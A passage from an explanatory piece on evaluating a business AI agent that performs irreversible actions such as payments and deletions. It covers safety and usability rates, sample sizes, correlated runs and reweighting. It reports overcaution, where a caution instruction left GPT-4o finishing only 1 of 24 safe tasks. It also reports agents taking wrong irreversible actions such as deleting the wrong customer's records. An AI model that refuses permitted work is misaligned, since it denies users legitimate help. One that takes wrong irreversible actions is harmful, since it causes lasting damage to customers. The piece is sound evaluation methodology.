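An agent that never acts never takes a wrong irreversible action, so the shop also has to measure how often the agent completes the tasks it should. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose three measures in *Designing for Doubt* (2026). The safety rate is the share of hazardous cases in which the agent stops. The usability rate is the share of safe cases in which it finishes the task without unnecessary friction. The informed refusal rate is the share of its stops in hazardous cases where it names what is missing, such as a payment reference. They made each safe case by taking a hazardous one and supplying the missing information or permission.

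Their results for GPT-4o show why the first two measures belong together.

| Safeguard | Safety rate | Usability rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| Written instruction to be cautious | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| Software check before each action | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The written instruction greatly improved safety, but with it GPT-4o completed only one of 24 safe tasks. The software check did well on both safety and usability, but with so few safe tasks, its true usability rate could be anywhere from about 73 to 99 percent.

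The shop can require an agent to meet its limit on wrong actions and also complete at least 90 percent of the irreversible tasks that give it no reason to stop. An agent that always refuses then fails, and so does one that takes too many wrong actions, however many tasks it completes. The paired scoring that Liu and colleagues used has a similar effect. Like them, evaluators should check the log of the agent's actions as well as its final message, and they shouldn't count a silent stop as a correct refusal, since the user wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

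Evaluators should record requests for permission separately from requests for a missing fact, then give each a suitable answer so the case can continue. Pochampally replied to agents' questions with a fixed approval. The agents went on to act after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only 65 of 107 other questions, many of which a plain "yes" didn't answer. A simulated user therefore has to be able to supply missing facts, such as which of two customers the agent should pay.

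Asking for approval protects the shop only if an employee reads the request. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent turned on automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Suppose the shop's agent asks before all 1,000 irreversible actions and ten of its proposals are wrong. Employees have to approve the 990 correct proposals and reject at least nine of the ten wrong ones to stay within the limit. Evaluators can test this too, by mixing wrong proposals with correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones employees approve.

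### Choosing the number of cases and runs

By the rule of three, the shop needs about 3,000 staged cases without a wrong irreversible action to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Getting the same evidence from ordinary traffic would take about 3 million tasks, or three years, because only one task in 1,000 has an irreversible step. If irreversible steps turn out to be ten times as common and the yearly limit stays the same, the shop would need 30,000 staged cases, or still 3 million ordinary tasks.

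Allowing one failure raises the number of staged cases needed from 3,000 to about 4,750. The shop should decide beforehand which number it will use. If it plans for 3,000 and adds the other 1,750 only after seeing a failure, an agent exactly at the limit has about a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

Kaur proposes choosing how much evidence to require by comparing how bad it would be to release a worse agent with how bad it would be to delay a better one. Suppose the evaluators think the agent's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. After 3,000 cases without a failure, they should still give the worse rate an 18 percent chance. If releasing the worse agent would be 100 times as bad as delaying the better one, Kaur's formula requires about 9,200 cases without a failure.

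All these numbers assume independent cases. Suppose the evaluators write only 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times. Runs of the same scenario tend to have the same result, so each additional run provides less information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 59 independent cases. Having no failures in 59 cases rules out only failure rates above about 5 percent, so the shop could still face 50 wrong irreversible actions a year.

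When the correlation is 1, each scenario counts as one observation no matter how often the evaluators repeat it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains this for groups of related questions. The correction also applies to average accuracy. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) states that a confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, which makes it about seven times as wide here.

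A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for ordinary tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two agents 64 times on each question in GAIA and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and how hard the questions were. At those values, the shop's 3,000 runs would be worth about 39 to 96 independent cases. The correlation for rare failures may be different.

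Kaur cautions that the design effect is only an approximation here and recommends the beta-binomial distribution, which lets the failure rate vary between scenarios. With a correlation of 0.5, that model lowers the upper bound from 5 percent to about 1.9 percent. The shop could still expect up to 19 wrong actions a year, so 30 scenarios are too few with either method.

Evaluators with a fixed number of runs should therefore use them on new scenarios. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that splitting 400 runs evenly across 100 tasks instead of ten lowers the standard error by 68 percent, if differences between tasks account for most of the variation. The shop should run 3,000 different scenarios once, then repeat the ones that fail to see whether each failure was random or consistent. The scenarios have to differ in more than customers' names, or their results will be correlated too.

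### Recovering the overall average

Because the staged cases contain far more irreversible tasks than real use does, a plain average of the results would be misleading. Suppose half of a test's 6,000 tasks are routine and half are irreversible. The agent gets 90 routine tasks and 30 irreversible ones wrong, so it fails 2 percent of the test. To estimate its error rate in real use, evaluators can apply the same correction as in importance sampling:

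- Each routine result gets a weight of 0.999 ÷ 0.5 = 1.998.
- Each irreversible result gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002.

The weighted number of errors is 90 × 1.998 + 30 × 0.002, or about 179.9. Dividing by 6,000 gives an overall error rate of 3.0 percent. The 30 irreversible errors contribute only 0.001 percentage points of this, yet they amount to a failure rate ten times the shop's limit. The evaluators therefore also have to report the two classes separately.

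The same weights let evaluators concentrate on cases likely to go wrong. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that language models' rare mistakes on simple mathematics problems cluster on a few inputs. In one set of problems, 81 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when one particular quantity was 35. By testing such inputs more often and reweighting the results, they estimated the failure rate with up to 156 times fewer runs. They also kept some inputs from the ordinary mix so that no single result could get an extremely large weight.

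For the shop, suppose 100 of the 1,000 irreversible tasks each year contain a reason to stop, and a separate program reliably prevents mistakes in the other 900. One wrong action a year is then a failure rate of 1 in 100 on the difficult tasks, and about 300 clean cases can support that rate. This smaller test is enough only if the program is reliable and the count of 100 is right. If 300 tasks are difficult, the shop needs about 900 clean cases.

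### One set of results, three verdicts

A useful report gives the number of different scenarios, runs and failures for each class, along with an upper bound on the failure rate. Kaur shows what can be lost without these details, using Anthropic's report on Claude 2 as an example. Anthropic counted four harmful results among 328 prompts, but it had sampled five answers to each. Readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful, even though users receive individual answers.

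Suppose the shop tests three models on 4,750 different irreversible scenarios, in the same proportions as in real use, and on a large sample of routine tasks.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks right | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| Irreversible tasks completed when there was no reason to stop | 97% | 95% | 91% |
| Wrong irreversible actions in 4,750 cases | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper bound on that rate (95% confidence) | 0.36% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
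| Expected routine errors a year | 19,980 | 39,960 | 99,900 |
| Estimated wrong irreversible actions a year | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

A defender of the repeated-performance standard compares the totals. Model C makes about 20,000 fewer routine errors a year than D and about 1.9 more irreversible ones, so C is better unless an irreversible error does more harm than about 10,500 routine errors. If a routine error costs 20 euros, that threshold is about 210,000 euros, and most wrong payments cost less. Even if C's true rate of irreversible errors is at its upper bound and D makes none, the threshold is still about 5,600 routine errors, or 112,000 euros.

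Under the mixed standard, C fails because the shop can't show that C's failure rate is below 0.1 percent, and the observed rate is about twice that limit. D and E both pass, and D ranks higher because it handles routine tasks better.

A defender of the single-case standard wants to know what happened in D's one failure. Suppose D deleted the wrong customer's records although its search had shown two customers with the same name, and repeated the mistake in 96 of 100 reruns. D had the information it needed, and every copy of it will probably make the same mistake. On this view, the shop shouldn't release D until someone fixes the problem, and E is the better choice for now. The evaluators would still have to check whether any of E's unnecessary stops could do lasting harm, for instance by delaying an urgent payment.

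More testing wouldn't settle these disagreements. The choice between C and D depends on how much worse an irreversible error is than a routine one, and on whether routine gains may make up for it at all. Defenders of the mixed and single-case standards disagree about D because they differ on whether a low failure rate can excuse a known, repeatable mistake.

If the shop's software required a customer number before any deletion, that would remove D's known failure without retraining the model, so most of D's other results would still apply. A defender of the single-case standard might then accept D, but someone who judges by totals could still prefer C, especially if the new check also prevents some of C's ten failures.

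### What to record after release

For every irreversible action, the shop should save everything engineers would need to rerun the decision, as well as the exact command, any question the agent asked and who approved the action. It should also give each task a number that links its actions, since Anthropic lacked such links and this limited what it could learn about its customers' agents.

When an agent stops before finishing a task, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend recording the time, the tool, the missing condition, the user's message, what the agent did next and the outcome. Without this record, an agent that stopped for a good reason can be hard to distinguish from one that crashed. Records of actions blocked by an employee or a software check are especially useful because such actions are likely to be more common than completed mistakes. If employees reject nine wrong payments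 in a month, the shop is relying heavily on their attention, even if it has lost no money.

Complaints alone will miss some errors. A supplier soon notices a missing payment, but a wrongly deleted record may go unnoticed until someone needs it. With 1,000 irreversible actions a year, or about four per working day, the shop can check each one.

A first year of a thousand irreversible tasks without a mistake is still consistent with a rate of up to three wrong actions a year. If the shop changes to a new model version every three months, each version handles only about 250 such tasks, and a clean record on those is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.2 percent. Evaluators should therefore repeat the staged tests for each new version and include any new kinds of cases found in the logs.

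The shop should also decide in advance what will make it restrict the agent. An agent that averages one wrong irreversible action a year has only about a 2 percent chance of making four or more in a given year, so four would be strong evidence that it exceeds the limit. But waiting for four would be reckless if the first one exposes a flaw that other customers could trigger the next day. After any wrong irreversible action, the shop can require human approval for that kind of action until engineers have rerun the decision and measured how often the agent repeats the mistake.
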